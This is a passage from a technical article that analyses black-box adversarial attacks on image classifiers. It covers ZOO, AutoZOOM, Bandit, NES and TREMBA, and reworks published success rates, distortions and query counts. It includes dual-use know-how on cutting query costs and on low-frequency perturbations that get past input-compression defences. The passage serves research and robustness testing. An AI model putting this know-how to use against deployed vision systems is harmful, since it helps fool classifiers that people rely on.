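Finally, $\rho$ falls during the attack. As the attacker descends within the smaller space, less of the remaining gradient lies there. At the lowest point the attacker can reach in that space, $\rho$ is zero, even if the gradient is still large in other directions of the full-size image space.

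### Larger perturbations, or none

Restricting the perturbation to a smaller space usually makes it larger. If the loss is linear, the smallest perturbation that lowers it by a given amount is $1/\sqrt\rho$ times as long in the smaller space as in the full one, or 2.2 times as long at $\rho=20\%$. A very small space may contain no successful perturbation within the valid pixel range.

Guo and colleagues measured this effect with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, so the difficulty of estimating gradients did not affect their results. Their images had 224 × 224 × 3 values. The L2 norms in the table are converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

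| Wave coefficients per channel | Variables | Success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 100% | 2.05 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.23 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.92 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.85 |

Keeping one coefficient in 64 made the perturbations 58% longer but didn't prevent any attack from succeeding. On a linear loss, that increase would correspond to $\rho\approx40\%$, about 26 times the break-even share of 1.56%, but this estimate is rough because the loss isn't linear over a whole attack. Distortion is slightly lower in the smallest space than in the next larger one, probably because only the easier images still have a successful perturbation there.

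Chen and colleagues tested ZOO with untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet images, using the 32 × 32 × 3 space throughout. The attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time with an average L2 norm of 1.20, compared with 100% and 0.37 for the white-box attack. The smaller space can't explain the whole difference, because ZOO also stopped after 1,500 iterations, and Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to improve both figures.

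### How much of the gradient is smooth

Ilyas and colleagues compared tiled gradients with the originals, which measures $\rho$ directly. Averaging a gradient over tiles projects it onto the space of tiled perturbations, so the cosine between the original and averaged gradients equals $\sqrt\rho$. For tiles of $k\times k$ pixels, $d/d'$ is about $k^2$, so breaking even requires a cosine above $1/k$. This threshold is only 0.17 for $6\times 6$ tiles, and the measured cosine stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

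They also ran the Bandit attack with and without tiles on 10,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts in the table are averages over the images on which the plain NES attack also succeeded, so that harder images don't distort the comparison.

| Attack | L∞: failures | Queries | L2: failures | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit without tiles | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
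| Bandit with tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Tiles cut the failure rate by at least half and reduced the queries by a factor of 1.7 under the L∞ limit and 2.4 under the L2 limit. Both factors are far below the 36-fold reduction in variables. Bandit moves the image a fixed distance at each step, so by the square-root rule, tiles would reduce the queries at most sixfold even if they captured the whole gradient. Bandit also reuses earlier estimates, which leaves fewer queries for the tiles to eliminate.

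The low-frequency version of the NES attack gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, keeping half of the frequencies in each direction and therefore a quarter of the coefficients. The average number of queries fell from 31,879 to 17,558, while the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6% and the distortion stayed about the same. Keeping a quarter of the coefficients can reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of four, or two with steps of fixed length, so the measured factor of 1.8 is about as large as one could expect.

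A smaller space might have helped more. In another test, Guo and colleagues added random noise of a fixed L2 norm to 1,000 images and counted how many changed label. Noise restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, 28 × 28 coefficients per channel, changed the most labels, and noise from the full space changed the fewest. If the loss is roughly linear, its typical change along a random direction is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho/d'}$, so this test also shows which space makes a single measurement most useful. That space is close in size to ZOO's first grid. The white-box distortions suggest a different optimum, since by the same linear estimate 14 × 14 coefficients would capture 17% of the squared gradient with a quarter of the variables.

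The best size also varies between images. Guo and colleagues ran a boundary attack at several sizes in parallel and repeatedly dropped the least successful half. This attack sees only labels and starts from a heavily distorted image that the network already misclassifies, so it only has to shrink the distortion. The larger spaces reduced the distortion quickly at first and then stalled, while smaller ones made slower but longer progress. ZOO uses the sizes in the opposite order, but it solves a different problem because it doesn't start from a misclassified image. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes a later label-only attack, PSBA, that searches for the best scale as it runs.

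Other attacks combine low frequencies with different search rules. In *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) used a random walk that chooses each step based on all earlier queries. They reported a higher success rate than the best existing attacks, with up to 24% fewer queries.

### Defended and newer models

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the benefit comes from low frequencies or just from having fewer variables. They compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, keeping the same number of coefficients in each case. Low frequencies always did best, and resizing the perturbation bilinearly gave the same pattern. This agrees with the break-even condition, under which an arbitrary smaller space has no advantage.

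Their attacks were either white-box or transferred from other networks, and their results depended on whether the target had a defence. On NasNet, an undefended ImageNet network, restricting the attack to low frequencies lowered its success rate. This is consistent with the savings in queries, because a white-box attacker already gets all the slopes from backpropagation and loses some by restricting the search.

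The restriction to low frequencies often helped even the white-box attack on a network with adversarial training. The four best defences from a 2017 competition, which processed the image before passing it to this network, gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the network was vulnerable to these perturbations because its adversarial training had rarely included them. $\rho$ may be larger against such a network than against an undefended one, but they didn't measure it.

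Guo and colleagues found a similar weakness in defences that compress the image as a JPEG or reduce it to three bits per colour value. The boundary attack made no progress against either defence with full-resolution noise, but low-frequency noise brought the perturbation's average L2 norm down to about 12 after 30,000 queries. Both defences remove fine detail, so they remove little of a smooth perturbation.

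Restricting perturbations to low frequencies works less well on small images, which have few frequencies to discard. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Sharma and colleagues' white-box success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 coefficients per channel to 46.4% with 16 × 16 and 37.0% with 8 × 8. Low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see. At an L∞ limit of 16 brightness levels on ImageNet, Sharma and colleagues could see them when they kept 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer. An attack that saves queries this way can therefore produce a more noticeable change at the same L2 or L∞ norm.

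Later attacks also sample their perturbations from low frequencies, including the label-only *QEBA* (2020) and the score-based *GSBA^K* (2025). *GSBA^K* keeps 9,408 of 150,528 coefficients, or 6.25%, in all its experiments. It takes that setting from earlier work, so its use of 6.25% is not independent evidence that this setting suits newer networks. Sharma and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested convolutional networks from before 2019. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, could have a different $\rho$.

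### Enlarging the grid during the attack

A small grid allows quick progress but may contain no successful perturbation. A large one probably contains one, but the attacker needs many more queries to find it. ZOO's hierarchical attack starts with the small grid and enlarges it when progress slows down. In the general scheme, Chen and colleagues enlarge it once the loss has almost stopped falling. In the bagel attack, they did so at two fixed points:

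| Iterations | Grid | Variables | Break-even $\rho$ | Average updates per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1.15% | 83 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 4.6% | 83 |
| 10,001–20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 18.3% | 26 |

At each change, the attacker has to find values for the larger grid that give the same full-size perturbation as before. Chen and colleagues write this as

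$$y_{\text{new}}=D_2^{-1}\big(D_1(y_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where $D_1$ enlarges the old grid to full size and $D_2$ enlarges the new one. In practice, the attacker simply enlarges $y$ from 32 × 32 × 3 to 64 × 64 × 3. If two neighbouring values in the old grid are 0.02 and 0.06, the new grid has 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 at the same places. Interpolating between these three gives the same pixels as interpolating between the original two, so the image, its scores and its distortion don't change.

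The match is exact if the new grid includes all the old grid points, and close otherwise. With waves it is always exact, because the attacker keeps the old coefficients and sets the new ones to zero.

The search therefore continues from the same loss, but can now also change finer details. At the end of a stage, most of the remaining gradient may lie in directions that the old grid couldn't represent, and the larger grid adds some of them. The attacker has already found the broad shape of the perturbation with 3,072 variables, so it doesn't have to be rediscovered with 49,152. Enlarging the grid never removes a solution, because the larger grid can produce every perturbation that the old one could.

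### The bagel attack with and without stages

To measure how much each technique contributed, Chen and colleagues repeated the attack that made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, leaving out one technique at a time. The full attack ran for 20,000 iterations of 256 queries each, for a total of 5.12 million queries, and took about 260 minutes.

| Version | Iteration of first success | Final L2 | Final objective |
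|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No reset of Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |
| No hierarchy | none | – | 62.4 |

With all techniques combined, the attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, in the middle of the last stage. Without importance sampling, it needed about 557,000 more queries. That left less time to shrink the perturbation, so the final distortion was 6% higher.

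Without the hierarchy, the attack progressed very slowly and failed. The objective fell from about 120 to 62.4. Even if the final value was all attack loss, the remaining gap in log scores was 6.2 with $c=10$, so the leading class scored at most about 500 times as high as the piano.

Chen and colleagues describe the attack space in this run only as large. If it was the 128 × 128 × 3 grid, it contained the successful perturbation from the full attack, and each variable received about 52 updates on average, twice as many as in the last stage of the full attack. The failure would then be good evidence that the early stages matter. If the run searched all 268,203 input values, each received fewer than ten updates. The comparison would then mainly show the benefit of a smaller space, which the attacker could also get without stages.

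The run without the hierarchy also had no small-grid perturbation to guide its importance sampling, so it may have lost the benefit of both techniques.

The bagel image proves that a difficult targeted attack on Inception-v3 was possible with scores alone, but one image can't show how often stages are necessary. Chen and colleagues chose it because even an untargeted attack on it had failed in the 32 × 32 × 3 space, so a larger grid was likely to help. The smallest grid was enough for about eight in nine of their untargeted test images. ZOO also picks its coordinates at random, and the table reports one run of each version. The attack failed without the hierarchy and succeeded with it, which is a large difference, but the 14% delay without importance sampling could be partly due to chance.

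## Searching through an autoencoder

Bilinear resizing restricts the attacker to a fixed set of perturbations, chosen without regard to what photographs look like. AutoZOOM can instead use a decoder learned from images. The decoder is part of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the decoder $D$ turns that list back into an image. Training minimizes the average squared difference between $D(E(x))$ and $x$. This requires images but no labels and no queries, so the attacker can train the decoder once and reuse it in every attack.

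The attack itself doesn't use the encoder. Tu and colleagues optimise a latent vector $z$ directly and add its decoded output to the original image:

$$x=x_0+D(z)$$

As with resizing, the original image keeps all its detail, even if the autoencoder reconstructs photographs badly. Resizing a grid of zeros gives zeros, but most neural networks add constants in each layer, so $D(0)$ may differ slightly from zero.

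### One update in latent space

Let $F(z)$ be the objective at $x_0+D(z)$. With one random direction per update, an iteration has four steps:

1. Decode $z$, add the result to $x_0$, query the model and compute $F(z)$.
2. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 with $d'$ entries, decode $z+\beta u$, add the result to $x_0$ and query again.
3. Multiply the measured slope by $b\,u$, as in a search over pixels, to get the estimate $g$.
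4. Give $g$ to Adam, which changes $z$.

The estimate has only $d'$ entries, but it still depends on the gradient of the objective with respect to the full-size image, $a$. The connection is the decoder's Jacobian $J$, a table with $d$ rows and $d'$ columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes with one latent variable. For a small $\beta$,

$$D(z+\beta u)\approx D(z)+\beta Ju,$$

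so the measured slope is $a\cdot(Ju)=(J^\top a)\cdot u$. Averaged over all directions, the estimate is $(b/d')\,J^\top a$, which is the image gradient passed back through the decoder. The attacker doesn't need to calculate $J$, because the two queries already include its effect.

Suppose one latent variable changes three pixels at rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the objective has slopes of 2, −1 and 0.5 with respect to those pixels. The latent slope is

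$$0.5\times2+0.2\times(-1)+0.4\times0.5=1.$$

Lowering the variable by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.1, to a first approximation. This change also darkens the second pixel, which on its own would raise the objective by 0.02. The attacker can't avoid this because the decoder changes the three pixels together.

In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the image moves by about $-\eta JJ^\top a$. This step therefore gives more weight to patterns that the decoder produces strongly and leaves out those it can't produce. With resizing, $J$ stays the same throughout the attack, but with a neural decoder it changes with $z$, so the available patterns change too.

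### Three small autoencoders

Tu and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each dataset. They report two sets of reconstruction errors, one with the architectures and one in the text.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 × 1 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 299 × 299 × 3 |
| Latent grid | 14 × 14 × 1 | 8 × 8 × 3 | 32 × 32 × 3 |
| Share of variables kept | 25% | 6.25% | 1.15% |
| Training images | 50,000 | 9,900 | about 9,000 |
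| Mean squared error, with architectures | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0102 |
| Mean squared error, in text | 0.0027 | 0.0049 | 0.0151 |

The MNIST encoder applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels with ReLU units, halves the resolution by max pooling, and combines the results into one channel. Its decoder applies 16 filters, doubles the resolution by repeating each value, and combines the results again. The CIFAR-10 version halves the resolution twice and then doubles it twice.

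On ImageNet, the encoder first shrinks the image to 128 × 128 by bilinear resizing, then halves its width and height twice. The decoder ends with a bilinear enlargement to 299 × 299 and a final layer of filters. The decoder's published layer list includes only one doubling, from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64, but gives 128 × 128 as the starting size for the final enlargement, so it probably omits a second doubling.

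The layer lists imply that these decoders have only about 300 weights for MNIST and 3,200 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet decoder is similar in size to the CIFAR-10 one. Networks this small are closer to learned resizing filters than to models of what particular objects look like.

The training digits came from MNIST8M, a much larger collection than MNIST. For CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images and kept the rest for the attacks. For ImageNet, they chose ten classes at random and took the attacked images, the target labels and the autoencoder's training images from them. Training ignored the labels, but they were needed to select the images. An attacker who didn't know the relevant classes in advance would have to train on a broader collection, which might work less well. The decoder's small size suggests that the difference would be modest.

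### Why a decoder of photographs might help

Tu and colleagues justify the autoencoder with an observation by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that a successful perturbation often resembles a faint "shadow" of the target class. They argue that a decoder trained to generate natural images should guide the search towards such shadows.

Training an autoencoder selects latent variables that reproduce the largest differences between photographs, but the attacker needs variables to which the classifier's loss is sensitive. The two sets overlap only if the classifier responds most to the patterns that vary most in photographs. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error finds the same space as principal component analysis, and in Bhagoji and colleagues' ten-step attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 networks, principal components did worse than random groups of pixels.

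Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how useful a decoder is in an attack. If pixel values have a range of 1, an error of 0.0102 corresponds to about 26 brightness levels per value, roughly 15 times the size of the perturbation that turned the bagel into a grand piano. The attack can still work because the decoder only has to produce a useful perturbation.

The ImageNet decoder's structure makes the shadow argument even less convincing. Its filters are so small that one latent value can influence only a patch about 45 pixels wide, or 15% of the image's width. With bilinear resizing, a grid value affects a patch about 19 pixels wide in one colour channel. The decoder can learn local textures and colour combinations, but the search has to build any larger shape from many values, as it does with resizing.

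Some evidence supports the general idea. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) searches the latent variables of a neural process, a different kind of reconstruction model. The model, trained on ordinary images, could reconstruct adversarial images made with a white-box attack but not images with random noise. Its decoder therefore filters out much of the noise that a search over pixels would waste queries on. This doesn't prove that AutoZOOM's much simpler decoder does the same.

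### Autoencoder against bilinear resizing

Tu and colleagues tested each decoder with each gradient estimator, always keeping the latent grid and the resizing grid the same size. The table gives the average number of queries to first success in targeted attacks with a starting weight of 10. They ran 450 attacks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used 50 images for ImageNet.

| Dataset | ZOO, bilinear | ZOO, autoencoder | AutoZOOM, bilinear | AutoZOOM, autoencoder |
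|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13,325 | 12,102 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,015 | 4,893 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 2,226,405 | 1,588,920 | 14,229 | 13,525 |

In AutoZOOM, the autoencoder reduced the number of queries by 17% on MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the averages differ by only 704 queries. If the counts varied between images by about as much as their average, which is common in such attacks, the standard error of each average would be around 2,000 queries, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the shadow argument were right, the gain should be clearer on ImageNet, where the autoencoder was trained on photographs of every target class.

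The gain on CIFAR-10 is large, but it may not come entirely from better perturbation patterns. All the attacks used a step size of 0.002, measured in latent units. If a decoder turns a latent change of 0.002 into a pixel change of 0.004, each update moves the image twice as far. When the attacks first succeeded on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's perturbations had 27% more distortion by Tu and colleagues' per-pixel measure, which is consistent with longer steps.

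The comparison also depends on how success is defined. When the attack had to bring distortion below a fixed threshold on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder needed 991 queries with a starting weight of 10, while resizing needed 835. With a starting weight of 1, the autoencoder needed only 346 and resizing 1,006. Tu and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reduce the distortion of some images when resizing cannot. At the higher weight, the autoencoder met the threshold in 99.7% of successful attacks and resizing in 99.0%, a difference of about three attacks. On ImageNet, the two methods needed almost the same number of queries to reach low distortion, 14,915 with the autoencoder and 15,064 with resizing.

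The autoencoder helped ZOO more on ImageNet. It raised the success rate from 76% (38 images) to 92% (46 images) and reduced the average number of queries by 29%. However, the perturbations at first success had four times the distortion, so some of this gain may again come from larger steps.

Tu and colleagues recommend bilinear resizing for testing a model's robustness in practice. It needs no training and is easy to set up. They acknowledge that the autoencoder's advantage is sometimes marginal, but expect better autoencoders to improve the results.

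### Autoencoder against no reduction

Tu and colleagues also compared the autoencoder with an AutoZOOM attack on all the pixels and found that the autoencoder needed 35% to 40% fewer queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result implies that the full-size attack took about 400 to 430 queries, fewer than the 624 with bilinear resizing. An 8 × 8 grid was apparently too coarse for these images, and the autoencoder compensated for this. On MNIST, both decoders needed fewer queries than the full-size search.

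On ImageNet, the full-size attack didn't succeed within its budget of 200,000 queries. Tu and colleagues say the autoencoder reduced the number of queries by at least 95%, but the attack with the autoencoder used 13,525, which is only 93% fewer than 200,000. The full-size attack may also have failed because of 32-bit rounding at its interval of $1/d$, and it might have succeeded with a wider interval.

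An independent test suggests the same. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, attacked four undefended ImageNet networks with AutoZOOM's autoencoder and with an NES attack on pixels. They changed each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels and allowed 50,000 queries. They used 20 samples per step for every method and tuned each method's learning rate. The table gives the range over the four networks. Trans-P-RGF and TREMBA also use networks that the attacker owns. The query averages include a method's failed attacks where the best method succeeded, counting each failure as up to 50,000 queries.

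| Attack | Untargeted: success | Queries | Targeted: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | 99.9–100% | 872–1,255 | 94–98% | 10,276–14,418 |
| AutoZOOM autoencoder | 94–96% | 3,754–5,184 | 26–32% | 37,628–40,195 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 99–100% | 130–806 | 92–98% | 2,262–10,048 |
| TREMBA | 100% | 61–183 | 96–99% | 853–1,210 |

The autoencoder did much worse than a search over pixels. On VGG19, three in four targeted attacks failed, and the successful ones took about 12,600 queries each, close to the figure for NES. Many images probably had no successful perturbation in the smaller space within such a tight limit. Raising the limit to 13 brightness levels roughly doubled the targeted success rate, to between 51% and 60%. This test doesn't rule out AutoZOOM's original attack, which minimises the L2 norm and has no such limit, but it shows that an autoencoder trained on photographs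 isn't a safe default for other kinds of attack.

Reducing the number of variables further, to 512 in an 8 × 8 × 8 latent grid, lowered untargeted success to between 64% and 72%.

The ranking changed on a defended ImageNet network, where the autoencoder attack succeeded on 39% of images and NES on 30%. Huang and Zhang suspect that low-frequency perturbations work better against defended networks, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' white-box results.

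### Decoders trained to attack

TREMBA, Huang and Zhang's own method, trains the decoder for the task it will perform. The attacker needs a source model, in this case an ensemble of four ImageNet networks with known weights. An encoder turns each training image into a latent vector, and a decoder turns this vector into a perturbation:

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(D(z))$$

The tanh keeps every perturbation below $\epsilon$. Training uses the Carlini-Wagner hinge loss to make these perturbations fool the source networks. The attacker then runs NES on $z$ against the real target, starting from the encoder's output for the attacked image. In the ImageNet tests, the training set was 49,000 validation images, and each target class required a separate generator.

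Trans-P-RGF helps to separate how much of TREMBA's advantage comes from the decoder and how much from the surrogate networks, because it uses the same four networks without a decoder. It starts from a perturbation that works on those networks and biases its random directions towards their gradients. On VGG19, targeted attacks took 12,283 queries with NES, 2,262 with Trans-P-RGF and 853 with TREMBA. VGG19 is closely related to VGG16, which was one of the four surrogates. On MobileNetV2, which has no such relative among them, NES needed 10,276 queries, Trans-P-RGF 10,048 and TREMBA 1,210.

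A decoder can therefore transfer information from surrogates that their gradients alone don't provide. The comparison with AutoZOOM suggests that this information matters most, since AutoZOOM's decoder, which lacks it, did worse than no decoder. The two decoders also differ in architecture, which could also explain the gap between them.

Some of TREMBA's successes are ordinary transfer attacks, in which the encoder's first perturbation works without any search and a single query confirms it. With a limit of 13 brightness levels, untargeted attacks on VGG19 and MobileNetV2 needed an average of eight queries. Each search step takes 20 queries, so at least about two thirds of these attacks must have succeeded with the first perturbation.

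Surrogates can also narrow the search space without a decoder. *Subspace Attack* (2019) searches directions spanned by surrogate gradients and finds that these directions align better with the target's gradient than random ones do.

Several later methods combine a learned latent space with surrogates. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes DifAttack, which trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images. The autoencoder separates adversarial features from visual ones, and the attack changes only the adversarial features. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains its generator on image pairs made with two surrogates, VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and also uses surrogates to estimate gradients during the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the existing decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, but obtains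 its gradients from a surrogate classifier. None of these results measures what a decoder trained only on unlabelled images can do.

### Generative models without a surrogate

Some attacks replace the image with the decoder's output instead of adding a perturbation. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains a generator and an inverter that maps an image to a latent vector. The attack then makes random changes to that vector, widening the search until the classifier's label changes. Reconstruction quality does matter here, because the final image lacks any detail the generator loses. *AdvFlow* (2020) combines NES with a normalizing flow, an invertible generative model, and reports less detectable perturbations than an NES-based attack without a flow. Because the flow is invertible, its latent space has as many dimensions as the image, so its benefit can't come from a smaller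 search space.

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply finite differences in the latent space of Stable Diffusion. They partly convert the image into noise and then restore it in five denoising steps. At the start and after each step, an ordinary score-based attack changes the latent variables by up to 0.1, using at most 60 or 120 queries each time. The maximum per image is therefore 360 or 720 queries.

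They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against eleven networks. Signed steps based on random forward differences reduced average accuracy from 89.4% to 21.3% with the smaller budget and 12.1% with the larger one. SimBA, which changes one latent variable at a time, reduced accuracy only to 79.6% and 70.8%. With so few queries, changing all the latent variables at once worked better.

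This attack needs no surrogate classifier, but it needs far more than AutoZOOM's small autoencoder: a large text-conditioned image generator, the name of the image's class as a prompt, and a separate optimisation to reconstruct each image. Using the prompt to also steer the image towards the classifier's second choice strengthened the attack, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 21.3% to 14.6% with the smaller budget, but it reduced image quality.

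This attack sets no limit on the change in pixel values, so its results are hard to compare with AutoZOOM's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared it mainly with transfer attacks and with a label-only search in the same latent space. Measuring the decoder's contribution would require a test against finite differences on pixels, with equal numbers of queries and equal distortion.

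## Query costs on ImageNet-size images

Reported query counts for the same attack can differ by a factor of more than 100. Some researchers count queries until the first success, some until the distortion falls below a threshold, and others over the whole run. Researchers also differ in how they treat failed attacks when they calculate averages.

### Three ways to count

For ZOO on MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues reported about 1.5 million queries per image, which matches two full trials of the constant $c$. Tu and colleagues reported averages of 13,325 to 35,738 queries to the first success, depending on the starting weight of the attack loss. When they also required the distortion to fall below a threshold, the averages were 31,322 to 47,343.

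Different settings explain some of this gap, but more of it comes from whether queries are counted over a whole run or only up to the first success. Tu and colleagues adjusted the weight within a single run of at most 1,000 iterations, or 256,000 queries, which is a sixth of the 1.5 million. Their lowest average to first success is one-nineteenth of that limit.

Tu and colleagues report that AutoZOOM with bilinear resizing reduced the number of queries on MNIST by 98.3%, a factor of 58, but this compares AutoZOOM at its fastest starting weight with ZOO at its slowest. If both start with a weight of 10, the factor is 22.

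### What to do with failed attacks

An attack that succeeds on more of the hard images can have a higher average query count than one that fails on them, because the average leaves out failures. Ilyas and colleagues ran three untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives each attack's failure rate and average query count. In the last column, the average is recalculated with every failure counted as 10,000 queries.

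| Attack | Failures | Average over its own successes | Average over images NES solved | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandit without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| Bandit with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |

On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack without tiles needed 30% fewer queries than NES. Its average over all its own successes was slightly higher than NES's because it also solved many images on which NES had failed. If it solved all of NES's images as well, the additional ones took an average of about 5,900 queries.

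Counting each failed attack as if it had used the full query limit avoids this problem but makes the average depend on the limit. A failed attack might have succeeded with one more query, or it might never have succeeded. The clearest reports give the success rate and the query limit next to the average.

### ZOO's own test on Inception-v3

ZOO's untargeted test on Inception-v3, with its 88.9% success rate and its L2 distortion of 1.20 against 0.37 for the white-box attack, allowed at most 384,000 queries per image, which took about 20 minutes. Chen and colleagues used only images of at least 299 × 299 pixels and skipped any that the network misclassified. (The success rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150, so the final number of images was probably slightly different.)

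Chen and colleagues don't report when the attacks first succeeded. Within the limit, ZOO could measure 192,000 slopes, fewer than the input values in one image. This was enough to update each variable in the 32 × 32 × 3 grid about 62 times.

### ZOO against AutoZOOM

Tu and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 correctly classified ImageNet images, with one random target label per image in the targeted test. ZOO had at most 20,000 iterations, or 5.12 million queries. AutoZOOM had 100,000 iterations, or 200,000 queries if it uses one direction at a time. Both used bilinear resizing, a starting weight of 10 and an Adam step size of 0.002.

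The iteration counts in the table are the query counts divided by 256 for ZOO and by 2 for AutoZOOM. The distortion threshold was $20\times10^{-5}$ for targeted attacks and $5\times10^{-5}$ for untargeted ones.

| | ZOO, targeted | AutoZOOM, targeted | ZOO, untargeted | AutoZOOM, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Queries to first success | 2,226,405 | 14,229 | 271,628 | 1,695 |
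| Iterations to first success | 8,697 | 7,114 | 1,061 | 848 |
| Per-pixel distortion at first success | 4.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Queries to reach the threshold | 2,296,294 | 15,064 | 334,902 | 4,639 |

AutoZOOM needed 156 times fewer queries than ZOO for a targeted attack and 160 times fewer for an untargeted one. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per 1,000 queries, the average successful targeted attack would cost about 2,226 dollars with ZOO and 14 dollars with AutoZOOM.

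Tu and colleagues don't say whether these averages include failed attacks, but this can be inferred from the query counts, because ZOO uses 256 queries per iteration. Multiplying ZOO's targeted average by its 38 successes gives a whole number of iterations, while multiplying it by all 50 attempts does not. The average therefore leaves out the 12 failures, and counting them at the full 5.12 million queries each would raise it to about 2.9 million. By the same test, ZOO's untargeted average covers only 43 images, which is the number of successes that also met the distortion threshold.

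The targeted distortion threshold is a weak test of whether AutoZOOM can match ZOO's distortion, because both attacks were already well below it on average when they first succeeded. The untargeted threshold is four times stricter. In the untargeted setting, ZOO needed 160 times as many queries as AutoZOOM to first succeed, but 72 times as many to reach the threshold. The gap narrowed because AutoZOOM needed nearly three times as many queries to reach the threshold as to first succeed, while ZOO needed only 23% more.

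It is also unclear whether the per-pixel L2 distortion that Tu and colleagues report is the norm or its square divided by the number of values. If it is the square, the threefold difference in the targeted test means a norm only 1.7 times as large.

### Where the gap comes from

Both attacks searched the same 3,072 variables, so dimension reduction can't explain the gap in queries. AutoZOOM's larger distortion can't explain much of it either. In the untargeted test, its first successes had only 1.3 times ZOO's distortion, yet the ratio between the attacks' query counts was about the same as in the targeted test.

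ZOO took only about 1.2 times as many iterations as AutoZOOM in both tests, so nearly the whole gap in total queries comes from the number of queries per iteration, which was 256 for ZOO and 2 for AutoZOOM. These counts don't explain how an AutoZOOM iteration could make about as much progress as a ZOO iteration that used 128 times as many queries.

The likely reason is that both attacks used Adam with the same step size. The distance Adam moves a variable is largely independent of how steep the slope is, so a ZOO variable moves by about 0.002 whenever the attacker measures it. In one iteration, ZOO moves 128 of the 3,072 variables, while AutoZOOM moves all of them, although mostly at random.

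To estimate roughly how much this could matter, let $\eta$ be the step size and $a$ the gradient with respect to the $d'$ grid variables. Suppose the components of $a$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. ZOO uses two queries to move one variable by $\eta$ in the right direction, which lowers the loss by about $0.8\,\eta\sigma$ on average.

AutoZOOM's estimate averages $(b/d')\,a$, and a typical entry of a single estimate has size $b\|a\|/d'$. Adam divides the running average of the estimates by this typical size. On average, the variables therefore move a distance $\eta$ along the gradient, which lowers the loss by $\eta\|a\|\approx\eta\sigma\sqrt{d'}$, also for two queries. AutoZOOM's advantage in progress per query is then

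$$\frac{\eta\sigma\sqrt{d'}}{0.8\,\eta\sigma}\approx1.25\sqrt{d'}.$$

The table compares this figure with the measured ratio of ZOO's queries to AutoZOOM's, always with a starting weight of 10 and bilinear resizing.

| Dataset | Variables | Calculated | Measured, targeted | Measured, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 196 | 18 | 22 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 17 | 16 | 46 |
| ImageNet | 3,072 | 69 | 156 | 160 |

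This simple calculation agrees surprisingly well with the results for targeted attacks on the small images. On ImageNet, it accounts for a factor of 69 in AutoZOOM's advantage over ZOO and leaves a factor of about 2.3 unexplained. It underestimates the advantage in all three untargeted tests. On the small images, AutoZOOM needed fewer than 100 queries for an untargeted attack, while ZOO uses 256 in a single iteration.

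The schedule for increasing the weight of the attack loss may account for some of the rest. The weight first increases tenfold after 1,000 unsuccessful iterations, which took AutoZOOM 2,000 queries and ZOO 256,000. If some images need a heavier weight before the attack can succeed, this rule alone would make the two methods take similar numbers of iterations. The published averages can't separate this effect from that of the step size, but an experiment could do so by giving ZOO larger steps and basing the schedule on queries.

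These conclusions are inferred from published settings and averages. They agree with the theory, in which random directions and coordinates perform nearly equally well when each uses its best step size.

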